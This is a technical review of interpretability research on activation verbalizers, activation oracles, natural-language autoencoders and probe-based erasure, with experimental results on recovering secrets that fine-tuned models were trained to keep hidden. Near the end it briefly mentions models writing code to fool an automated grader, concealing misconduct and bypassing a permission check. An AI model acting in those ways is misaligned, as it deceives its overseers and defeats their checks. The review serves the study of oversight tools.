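Activation oracles extend this approach to more varied training data. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the oracle a question along with one placeholder token for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, they add the target's activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

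h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The added vector always has the same length as h, so activations from different layers are added at a similar scale. The oracle receives the direction of v but not its length. The training set of about a million examples combines three tasks: answering questions about a system prompt, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting up to 20 tokens that come before or after the passage behind the activations. Training on the earlier tokens directly rewards the oracle for recovering the text.

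*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced natural-language autoencoders, which don't need questions with known answers. A verbalizer turns an activation into a description, and a second model, the reconstructor, estimates the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains the two together to make the estimate match the original. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains, the reconstructor is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads the description inside a fixed prompt, and a linear map with an offset converts its last activation into the estimate. Training was unstable without a warm start, so both models first learned from Claude-written summaries of the text that preceded each activation,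 which means the verbalizer begins by learning to describe text.

### Answering from the recovered prompt

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether verbalizers reveal more than the prompt in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They call information privileged if inspecting a model's internals can reveal it but prompting the model can't. Their first experiments used a benchmark from earlier work on verbalizers, with questions such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. The target and the verbalizer were either both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or both Ministral-8B-Instruct.

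The baseline gave the same model the target's input as text, followed by the question, with no activations. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens. Patchscopes had an advantage because it produced one output for each layer of the verbalizer and was marked correct if any of them was right.

The text baseline averaged 0.64 for Llama, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38. For Ministral, the text baseline averaged 0.68, compared with 0.61 for LIT and 0.27 for Patchscopes.

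A second experiment tested whether the activations contain enough information about the prompt to answer the benchmark's questions. Li and colleagues trained a separate Llama model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct input text from activations. They applied it to layer 15 activations from the benchmark, then gave an ordinary Llama the reconstructed text and the question, but not the activations. The table gives the results for Llama, with the verbalizers' scores averaged over layers 1 to 15.

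| Question | LIT | Patchscopes | Original text | Reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
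| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The reconstructed text was as useful as the original, so a verbalizer with access to all the activations could reach LIT's average by recovering the prompt and answering from its own knowledge.

Inversion was harder from a single activation. With the best combination of models, answers from the reconstructed text averaged about 0.31. Patchscopes scored about 0.10 when limited to one layer and one output, so much of its 0.38 came from having many attempts.

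Li and colleagues report that inversion always beats verbalization in a comparison at layer 15, but their detailed results include exceptions. On athletes' positions, LIT scored 0.68 at that layer, while the best score from reconstructed text was 0.58. LIT also beat the original text on both questions about athletes. This could be a sign of privileged information, but LIT had learned to answer briefly, which helps when only the first 20 tokens count.

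As with text-only baselines for probes, these experiments show that a verbalizer could succeed through the text, but they don't show that LIT does. The comparison is also less informative than it looks because the verbalizer and the target are the same model. A verbalizer that perfectly reported the target's knowledge should score about as well as the target does when asked directly, which is what the text baseline measures. Equal scores would therefore be expected whether LIT reads the target's knowledge or reconstructs the prompt. Li and colleagues' main conclusion, that this benchmark cannot distinguish these two possibilities, is well supported.

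### When the target and the verbalizer know different things

To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues trained target models on invented biographies. Each person had six attributes, including a country of origin, a favourite food and a favourite sport. The verbalizer had never seen the biographies, and the question named the person without giving the attribute.

In the first version of the data, attributes matched stereotypes associated with the person's name. LIT named the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for the text baseline. Li and colleagues then shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a new target. LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3%, and its answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the ones the new target had learned. So most of LIT's original 72% accuracy came from guessing based on the name.

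In a third version, both the people and their attributes were made up, and LIT and Patchscopes scored zero on every question. This test is very demanding because the verbalizer would have to produce names of foods and sports it had never encountered. Li and colleagues therefore trained a verbalizer on such biographies too, with at most ten possible values for each attribute. They used it to read one target that had learned the biographies and another that had not. The table gives accuracy averaged over the six attributes.

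| Target knows the people | Verbalizer knows the people | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| No | Yes | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Both methods did at least as well when the target had no information about the people. A verbalizer that reported only the target's information about them should have failed in the last row. Guessing among ten values already gives about 10%, and more for Patchscopes with its many attempts, so the exact scores are hard to interpret. But there is no sign that the target's information helped.

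The target's knowledge may also have been hard to find, since a linear probe trained on the knowledgeable target's activations averaged only 0.25. The failures of LIT and Patchscopes may therefore reflect what those activations contained as much as the limits of the verbalizers. Li and colleagues tested only models of about 8 billion parameters, mostly on question-answering tasks, so larger verbalizers may behave differently.

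### Removing the answer from the text

A better way to test a verbalizer is to ask it about something that the target learned in training and that the target's prompt does not reveal. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles only on activations from an ordinary model, then applied them to copies of that model that had learned secrets through fine-tuning.

One test used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to help a user guess a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best existing method that inspects a model's internals. In another test, the target had learned to follow hidden instructions without revealing them, and the oracle scored 59% against 52%. The second result is weaker evidence of privileged information because the instructions were in the prompt, written in base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and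 digits. An oracle could recover and decode that string without any information about how the target interpreted it.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested invented biographies with shuffled attributes. The target's input was only "My name is" and a name, and the oracle had to give the person's attributes. Accuracy for the open models rose from about 5% with an untrained verbalizer to about 14% with the full training set. It reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, where the choice of training data made no clear difference. The fine-tuned targets answered such questions correctly more than 80% of the time, so the oracles failed to recover most of the information the targets could report.

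Some of the 14% could be lucky guesses, since a trained oracle answers more directly than an untrained one and some attributes have few plausible values. Running the oracle on activations taken from the target before it learned the biographies would measure how often it guesses correctly. The last row of Li and colleagues' results follows the same reasoning.

Subtracting activations can also cancel the effect of the text. Karvonen and colleagues ran the same harmless prompt through a model before and after fine-tuning, and gave the oracle the difference between the activations. An agent using the oracle's answers could typically identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. It scored an average of 2 out of 5, about the same as an existing method that requires tuning for each task. Higher scores required recognising that something was wrong with the model, but most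 of these models behaved normally outside the subject they were fine-tuned on.

### Identical words in different contexts

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) released AObench, a set of tests meant to resist text inversion. One test takes activations from the same tokens in different preceding contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ. An oracle that reads only those tokens would fail, but one that reconstructs the earlier text could still pass, because activations carry information forward from that text.

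Bauer and colleagues also changed the training questions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and ask about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. This change alone raised the average score on AObench, adjusted for chance, from 0.244 to 0.310. Other changes, such as reading several layers at once, brought it to 0.435. Bauer and colleagues say that capability improved marginally, and that the specificity and usability of the answers improved more.

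Some apparent failures came from the scoring. On a sycophancy test, the original oracle usually answered "No" and was 50% accurate, but scoring examples by its relative preference for "Yes" over "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83. The oracle's outputs contained a useful signal, but the threshold was badly placed, which is also common with probes.

A more serious doubt comes from a text-only control that Bauer and colleagues ran early in the project. They trained a model on the same tasks using all the preceding text instead of activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They mention this only in a footnote and don't consider it strong evidence. If the result holds up, oracles would add little as monitors wherever the text is available, but they could still help establish what a particular activation contains or compare two models that read the same text.

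### The same text from different models

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) made such a comparison in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. In the same-text condition, every version read the request "Give me a hint about your secret word" and then a fixed neutral reply, such as "I understand." The experimenters supplied the reply, so the models could not add clues to it. An oracle trained only on the original Qwen then read the activations from the reply.

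No reader of the text alone could do well here. With identical text, its answers would follow the same pattern for all five models. If it answered "leaf" with probability p₁, "moon" with probability p₂ and so on, its average accuracy would be

(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅) / 5 ≤ 1/5

because the probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Always guessing "book" would give 100% on one model and zero on the others, which also averages 20%.

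The oracle did far better on models trained to cooperate by giving hints. Its accuracy ranged from 40% to 96% across words, averaging 64% for models trained only on the guessing game and 78% for models also trained on ordinary conversations. The accuracy for each word is based on only 25 answers, but the averages are too high for text inversion or guessing to explain. This is strong evidence that an oracle can recover a fact its target learned in training, even when that fact appears nowhere in the text.

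The oracle did much worse on models trained to refuse all attempts to extract the word, with accuracy between 0% and 8% in the same-text condition. Linear probes identified the word perfectly for both kinds of model, but they may have done so by recognising the individual models, since activations from the same models appeared in both training and test data. To check for guessing, Bersia and Gaintseva also used unrelated prompts, such as arithmetic questions, and the oracle named the secret word in none of the answers they scored.

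Bersia and Gaintseva found that training an oracle on activations from the model it would inspect made it worse at naming that model's secret word. For cooperative models trained only on the game, they report 94% accuracy for the original oracle, 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different word, and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same word. These headline figures may come from a narrower comparison, because the original oracle's detailed results average only about 79% over the four kinds of prompt related to the secret. The pattern also appeared in a model with two secrets, where oracles trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a lower probability than other oracles did, and those trained on a "moon" model did the same with "moon".

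Perhaps the oracle learned to ignore the secret because it was present in all the training activations but never helped to answer a training question. A probe on the oracle's own activations could still identify the word, and undoing the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 raised the word's probability by a factor of 1.5 to 3. A verbalizer's failure to mention something is therefore weak evidence that the target's activations don't contain it.

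### Accurate reconstruction and invented details

A natural-language autoencoder can rebuild an activation from a false description, so accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the description is true. The description only has to contain enough information to rebuild the activation. For example, if the verbalizer writes "green" whenever the key is in the red box, a reconstructor trained alongside it can learn that "green" means the red box and rebuild the activation perfectly.

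*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found such private codes in a synthetic setting where the true facts were known. The share of claims that the reconstruction depended on exceeded the share that were true by 0.30 to 0.80. A publicly released autoencoder for a Qwen model reconstructed activations well above chance by conveying the gist, so its reconstruction doesn't confirm the individual claims in its descriptions.

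A description can also be good enough to identify an activation without being a good description of it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which a description was enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes classified the same activations better than the verbalizer did. Chalnev concluded that the high retrieval score mostly confirmed that the training cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good.

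Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, tried to reduce invented content by separating reading the activation from answering questions about it. Their method, AVPO, first reconstructs the source text from the activation at the last token, without access to any question. A separate language model then answers questions using only that reconstruction. Li and colleagues had used the same procedure to expose text inversion. A person can inspect the reconstruction to see whether a wrong answer came from it or from the model that answered.

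After ordinary training, Zhao and colleagues generated several reconstructions of each text and trained the model to prefer the better ones. The score for a reconstruction was

R = 0.35G + 0.35D + 0.30A

where G and D measure how well it supports answers about the gist and a detail, and A measures how well its proper nouns and numbers match the original. With Llama-3.1-8B as both target and decoder, this preference training raised the overall score for gist and detail questions from 0.458 to 0.608. The best competitor scored 0.492. That was *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), which trains a single decoder to read activations from different models. However, the language model that judged these answers had also supplied the rewards for gist and detail, so part of the gain may reflect that judge's preferences.

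One test covered 250 short clinical summaries, each giving a patient's name, age, sex, main complaint and one finding. It used fixed rules to check the names, ages and sexes.

| Method | Correct name | Invented name | Age within two years | Correct sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Activation Verbalizer | 8% | 87% | 32% | 100% |
| Activation oracle | 1% | 99% | 33% | 99% |
| LatentQA | 9% | 90% | 39% | 100% |
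| AVPO before preference training | 0% | 6% | 49% | 96% |
| AVPO after preference training | 3% | 10% | 27% | 70% |
| No information about the patient | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% |

AVPO produced far fewer made-up names than the other methods, but this was already true before preference training. The reason is probably its two-stage design, since the second model can decline to answer when the reconstruction contains no name, while the other verbalizers answer almost every question. AVPO still rarely recovered the right name, so the improvement is mainly that it gives no name instead of a false one, which is better for anyone who might act on the output.

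Preference training also made some results worse. Accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 96% to 70%, the same as the answering model achieved with no information. The share of highly repetitive reconstructions on the main test set rose from 0.6% to 28.4%.

"Faithful" here means faithful to the source text. AVPO can show how much of a text an activation preserves, but it isn't trained to report what the target inferred or learned elsewhere. It would recover nothing useful from "I understand" in Bersia and Gaintseva's experiment.

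Sampling several answers can also filter out some invented ones. On a secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6% of the time with a single answer. When they kept only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. This filter would not remove a guess that the verbalizer makes every time, like the stereotyped countries in Li and colleagues' test.

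### Predicting the effects of prompt edits

A verbalizer might describe an activation correctly without helping anyone understand why the model behaved as it did. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of usefulness directly. If a tool reveals the cause of a behaviour, its users should be better at predicting which prompt changes will alter that behaviour.

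The CHIVE system collects the test cases automatically. It runs a target model 30 times on each prompt, and a second model looks through the responses for unexpected behaviour. An investigating agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. In each experiment, it edits the prompt, samples the target again and measures how much the behaviour's frequency changes. An independent judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. The explanation may be wrong, so the evaluation uses only the measured effects.

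In one case, Gemma made a coding error that seemed to come from misleading parameter names. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error, and CHIVE can test that without looking inside the model.

Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript, a behaviour and a proposed edit, and asked it for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some conditions, it could also make five calls to a tool that reads the target model's activations. The tools were an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into a weighted sum of learned components that researchers label afterwards. All three had helped in earlier tests on models fine-tuned to have hidden properties.

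None of the tools improved on reading the transcript alone. The result held for two target models, three families of predicting model and several attempts to use the tools better. It is more convincing because all four researchers had helped to develop activation oracles, and three had also worked on natural-language autoencoders.

The tools sometimes helped. In the coding example, the autoencoder's output described the model as probably generating a random integer between "min" and "max", which pointed to the misleading names. In other cases, the output omitted the relevant information or misled the predictor. The outputs usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the transcript already showed, but almost never described the feature as the cause of the behaviour.

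Thirty responses are enough to detect large effects but not small ones. If an edit reduced a behaviour from 50% of responses to 30%, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 30) ≈ 0.12

so the 20-point change would be less than two standard errors. Noise in the labels could hide a small benefit from the tools. It is less likely to hide a large one, since the system carried out thousands of investigations.

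This result is compatible with the success of oracles on secret words. CHIVE's edits concern causes visible in the prompt, so a capable reader of the transcript already has most of the relevant information. In Bersia and Gaintseva's same-text condition, the transcript contained none of that information.

Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why their result doesn't settle how useful these tools are elsewhere. Anthropic, where three of them work, uses such tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. Those investigations usually concern questions that nobody can answer by sampling the model again. They also involve more sophisticated behaviour than most of CHIVE's cases, such as writing code to fool an automated grader, and a model may represent such behaviour more distinctly. Investigators can focus on unusually specific or surprising outputs, which may be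 more informative than the average one. They often want to know what a model believed, such as whether it knew its code concealed misconduct, rather than what it would have done with another prompt.

Karvonen and colleagues also point out the limits of this defence. Failure on simple behaviours with checkable causes gives little reason to expect success on harder ones. Most system-card case studies don't compare the tools' findings with those of someone who read only the transcript, so it is unclear how much the tools added. Statements about a model's beliefs also often imply a prediction about its behaviour. For example, learning that a model regarded its bypass of a permission check as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check had it thought otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive until someone tests them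 by changing the prompt or the activations, though they note that designing a change that isolates the suspected cause is often difficult.

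## Removing the information from the activations

In the box example, editing the text cannot show whether the model uses the copy of the colour that the probe reads, because the edit may change another copy too. To test this, an experimenter has to leave the text unchanged, run the network up to the probe's layer, edit the activation there, and run the later layers on the edited activation. Erasure is an edit meant to remove one property and leave the rest, unlike swapping in another input's activations.

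### Deleting one direction

The simplest edit deletes the direction that a probe uses. If ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, the edited activation is

h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

With h = (2, 1) and ŵ = (0.6, 0.8), for example, h · ŵ is 2 and h′ is (0.8, −0.6). Every edited activation has no component along ŵ, so the probe gives every input the same score. The experimenter then measures how far the model's accuracy falls.

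Deletion can also cause spoofing because it sets the component to zero, which may be an unusual input for the later layers if the component normally lies between 8 and 12. Setting the component to its average is a milder edit and makes the probe just as uninformative.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that the deletion leaves the information in the activations, so the change in accuracy doesn't show whether the model needs what the probe reads. People often take a large fall as evidence that it does and a fall near zero as evidence that it doesn't. Jiang trained small models on synthetic tasks. In Parity, the model reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports at each position whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In Dyck, it reads a string of brackets and reports how many are open. The models included transformers, older recurrent networks, and Mamba, an architecture that carries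 a running state from token to token instead of using attention.

After deleting a probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the edited activations. The original and new probes both had an accuracy of 1.000 for a transformer on Dyck, and had accuracies of 0.987 and 0.988 for a Mamba model on Parity. The new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's in 58 of 60 trained models. Refitting is the right check here because the question is whether any linear probe can still recover the property, although it made a model's truth probes harder to compare across prompts.

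Deleting the direction a probe reads can leave the same information elsewhere in the activation. Suppose h = (y, y), where y is the label, and the probe reads only the first number. Deleting its direction leaves (0, y), so the original probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second number. The model's accuracy collapses if its later layers read only the first number and doesn't change if they read only the second, even though the activation contains y in both cases.

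A large fall in task accuracy is still informative if it exceeds the fall from comparable random edits. Jiang deleted random directions along which the activations varied about as much as along the probe's direction, and accuracy barely changed. On Dyck, deleting the probe's direction reduced task accuracy by close to a third. This suggests that the later layers relied on something in that direction, even though the same information was available elsewhere. The result is evidence that the model used the information, but not that it needed it for the task.

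When deletion barely lowers task accuracy, the result is harder to interpret. In a larger Mamba model, the activations varied no more along the Parity probe's direction than along a random one, so deleting that direction hardly changed the activations. The result also depends on the layer. In some of the small Mamba models, a Dyck probe was perfect at several layers, but deletion lowered task accuracy by 12–14% at one of these layers and not at all at the next.

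### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, remove a property by deleting directions until no linear classifier can find it:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors for which its weights give a score of zero. For a property with two values, this deletes one direction.
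3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations and delete the direction it uses.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

The directions are at right angles to each other, so k rounds on a two-valued property give the single projection

P = I − ŵ₁ŵ₁ᵀ − ŵ₂ŵ₂ᵀ − … − ŵₖŵₖᵀ

where I leaves a vector unchanged, and the edited activation is Ph. In the two-number example, the first round deletes the first number and the second round deletes the other. On real word vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-biased from female-biased words from 100% to 49.3%.

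The number of rounds depends partly on which directions the classifiers use. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested a single projection that uses the average vector of each class. On gender in word vectors, this projection protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method and changed the similarities between words less. The same idea works in the two-number example, where the averages for y = 0 and y = 1 differ along the direction (1, 1). Deleting that direction leaves (0, 0) for both labels. One deletion can therefore be enough, but a trained probe's direction may not be the right one to delete.

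### Measuring behaviour after erasure

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used iterative projection to erase grammatical properties from BERT's final activations, then measured how well it could still predict the word at each position. In the first experiment, BERT's input included the word, so its accuracy before the erasure was about 94%. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

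| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
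| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The part-of-speech results are good evidence of use, because erasure did far more damage than random removal. Probes found phrase boundaries easily, but erasing them did no harm at this layer. BERT may have used them earlier, since erasing them from middle layers lowered accuracy somewhat when BERT had to guess hidden words.

Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations are important for predicting words, but the evidence is weak. BERT's activations contain 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions leaves very little information of any kind, and removing random directions was almost as destructive. When words were hidden, both edits reduced accuracy to 4.67%. Their finding that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with importance is also tentative because it is based on these six properties.

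The types of error are further evidence that BERT uses part-of-speech information. After erasure, its accuracy on hidden conjunctions fell from 78.0% to 4.3%, while its accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times afterwards. General damage to the activations would not readily explain why BERT began to confuse these particular classes.

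Another control tests whether the erasure removed more than the intended information. Elazar and colleagues gave the correct label back as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Word accuracy recovered to 97.3% for the 12-class parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had probably removed other information too. This control can make an erasure look more selective than it was, because the label can also supply information that the activations never contained. Adding the label to intact activations raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

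A property erased at one layer can still be present in later layers. When the researchers erased the 12-class parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 5.7 to 12.7 points of accuracy. The later layers may have rebuilt the property from nonlinear traces or from special tokens that they had not edited. If the model's behaviour doesn't change after an early erasure, the experimenter should therefore train new probes at later layers too.

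### Erasing a whole subspace

Jiang used iterative projection to repeat the deletion experiments, with random subspaces of the same dimension as a control. The measure was

relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

so 0 means no loss and 1 means a fall to chance. On Parity and a task that involves composing permutations, erasing the subspace cost the small models between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Random subspaces cost at most 0.039. The paper's main text puts the cost of deleting a single direction on these tasks at 0 to 4.9%, though an appendix gives 19% and 32% for two of the Parity models, so the contrast may be less sharp than it looks.

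Jiang also fine-tuned two larger pretrained models, the transformer Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, on the same tasks. On Parity, erasure caused a relative accuracy drop of 0.71 in Pythia and 0.89 in Mamba, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for random subspaces. Since chance is 50%, a model that began at 98% would fall to about 64% with a drop of 0.71 and to 55% with a drop of 0.89. The results varied a lot between the four training runs of each model, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia.

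The erasure was usually incomplete in the pretrained models. Jiang allowed up to 256 directions to be removed from activations of 768 numbers, and a new probe reached chance in only 4 of 16 runs. After the edit, probes still identified parity with average accuracies of 53.8% in Pythia and 63.5% in Mamba. On Dyck, where chance is 9.1%, they reached 42.0% and 49.2%. Jiang treats the drops in model performance as lower bounds on the drops that complete erasure would cause. This is reasonable for Parity, where random removal did little harm. On Dyck, however, removing a random subspace caused a drop of 0.418 in Pythia, so general damage may account for much of the 0.918 drop after erasure.

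The small models had the same difficulty on Dyck. For all of them, erasure reached its limit of 100 out of 128 directions before the probes fell to chance. Jiang therefore compared the edits at 32 directions, where erasure reduced the transformer's performance by 0.83 and removing a random subspace reduced it by 0.04. This supports the claim that the model uses the erased directions, but it doesn't establish that the model needs the bracket count, because probes could still recover some of it.

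The Parity results are also not very surprising, because the probe's label was the answer the model had to give and most of these erasures were at or near the last layer. Only a normalisation step and a linear output follow the last layer, so an edit that stops every linear probe from recovering the answer should usually stop the model from giving it too. The Dyck erasures at earlier layers are a better test of whether the model uses the information.

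One small Mamba model is an exception. Deleting 23 directions from its last layer reduced a new Parity probe's accuracy to 51.4%, but the model's own accuracy did not fall. The activation may still have contained the answer in a nonlinear form that the normalisation step then made readable, but Jiang's experiments don't show whether this happened.

### Brackets a model can count but may not need to

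In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) looked for information that a model encodes but doesn't use. Their two-layer transformers read strings of nested brackets, such as "([{}])", and predicted the next bracket. To close a pair correctly, a model needs the type of the most recent bracket still open. It less obviously needs the depth (how many brackets are open) or the distance between two brackets in the nesting structure.

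A probe identified the bracket type perfectly. The depth probe's predictions correlated with the true depth at 0.67, and the distance probe's correlated with the true distance at 0.35. The researchers trained the probes on clean strings, then applied them unchanged to strings where one opening bracket had been replaced with another type. At the replaced bracket, the type probe always predicted the new type, while the depth probe's accuracy stayed the same. Both responses are correct, because the edit changed the type but not the depth.

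To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers deleted directions from the residual stream. Deleting the 8 main directions of the distance probe lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 1.5 points, while deleting 8 random directions lowered it by 48.5. Deleting the depth directions had no effect on harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 96.7 points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random connection.

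The attention result is strong evidence that the models find the right bracket through that connection. The evidence that they don't use depth or distance is weaker. Sharma and colleagues don't report refitting a probe after the deletion, so the deleted information may have survived in other directions. Deleting the type probe's directions also did much less damage than blocking attention, even though a model must know the type to choose the right closing bracket. So in these models, a small drop after deletion is not good evidence that the information is unused.

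The location of the edit may also explain the small effects. The probes read the final layer, after the attention step has already found the matching bracket. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, the vectors used to compute attention, the share of attention on the matching bracket started near 1 and fell by 0.78 to 0.89. The paper doesn't report a comparable removal of random directions for this test, but Sharma and colleagues accept that the probe's directions help direct attention. Their overall conclusion, that depth and distance are decodable but not causally necessary, therefore holds at most for the final residual stream.

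### Moving the probe and moving the answer

Tiwari and colleagues measured two effects of each edit, the change in the model's true-or-false answer and the change in the probe's score. They had used a sparse autoencoder to write each activation as a sum of components, so they could remove a set S of components with

h′ = h − Σ fᵢdᵢ, summed over the components i in S

where dᵢ is a component's direction and fᵢ is how active it is on that input. The table compares sets of 16 components chosen in different ways, including the shared components that ranked highly for both the probe and the model's output.

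| Rule for choosing the components | Answers flipped | Relative shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High rank for both probe and output | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Closest alignment with the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Largest effect on the output, estimated from gradients | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the components most closely aligned with the probe changed its score three times as much as removing the shared components did, but flipped half as many answers. It also removed more of the activation, 13.9% of its length compared with 5.7%, so the size of the edit can't explain the smaller effect on answers.

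However, the components in the first row had the largest effect on both the probe and the answers. The rule in that row accounts for how active a component is, whereas alignment considers only its direction, and a component can point the same way as the probe but rarely be active. The probe direction did matter, since deleting all of it flipped 18.1% of answers. The experiment therefore shows that the probe's weights alone are not enough to identify the causally important components, which is a narrower claim than the paper's title, *Decodability is Not Causality*.

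Tiwari and colleagues checked that every edited output was still "True" or "False", which rules out a complete breakdown but not a general bias towards one answer. In a test on 800 statements, removing shared components changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Some imbalance was likely because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times, but 12% of its "True" answers changed, compared with 4% of its "False" answers. The researchers attribute this to the removal of evidence for truth, but a push towards "False" unrelated to the truth of the statements could produce the same pattern.

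### Do a probe and its model depend on the same components?

An experimenter can damage earlier parts of the network, instead of editing the activations a probe reads, and compare how the damage affects the probe's output and the model's answer. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *SCIURus* with probes that predict whether a model knows the answer to a question. They had each of eight models, with 2 to 13 billion parameters, answer every question 32 times, and trained a probe on the last layer to predict the share of correct answers.

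In one experiment they replaced the input vectors for the subject of a question with zeros, then restored the model's original activations at one location at a time. If the probe and the answer depend on the same locations, each restoration should repair both by the same proportion:

(m_restored − m_damaged) / (m_intact − m_damaged) = (p_restored − p_damaged) / (p_intact − p_damaged)

where m is the probability of the correct answer's first token and p is the probe's output. In most cases, this equation predicted more than 60% of the variation in m across locations.

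Restoring an activation did not always affect the probe and the model's answer in the same way. When the question was who owns Google Street View, restoring the activation at the word "Google" raised the probe's confidence but lowered the probability of the correct answer, which is also "Google". At the final token, information also often reached the probe and the answer through different layers.

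In another experiment, Teplica and colleagues set the output of one attention or feed-forward layer at a time to zero. The layers that affected accuracy most also tended to affect the probe most, but the match was looser, explaining a median of 33% of the variation. To test whether the match could be due to chance, they shuffled the results among layers of the same type. In 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, the real match was better than shuffling would produce, at the 5% significance level. A third experiment, which removed random groups of layers, gave similar results.

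The authors conclude that answering and estimating confidence share circuits. The experiments support a common origin, at least for questions that depend on recalling facts, but they don't show that the model uses the probe's confidence estimate to answer. If one part of the network retrieves a fact, and both the answer and the probe depend on that retrieval, damaging that part will affect both. The authors also acknowledge that removing some early or late layers damages the model's language in general, which could produce part of the match.

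### Checking that the edit did what it was supposed to do

An edit inside the network can change the answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call such a route a dormant parallel pathway. Suppose an activation has two numbers, (c, d). The first is +1 when the key is in the red box and −1 when it is in the blue box, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, but later layers would respond if it changed.

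A direction that mixes the two, v = (1, 1)/√2, separates red from blue perfectly. If an experimenter replaces the component along v of a blue prompt, (−1, 0), with that of a red prompt, (1, 0), the result is (0, 1). The change in the second number may switch the answer to "red", which would wrongly suggest that the model was already using c. Deletion has the same problem, because removing the component along v from (c, 0) leaves (c/2, −c/2), where the second number varies with c.

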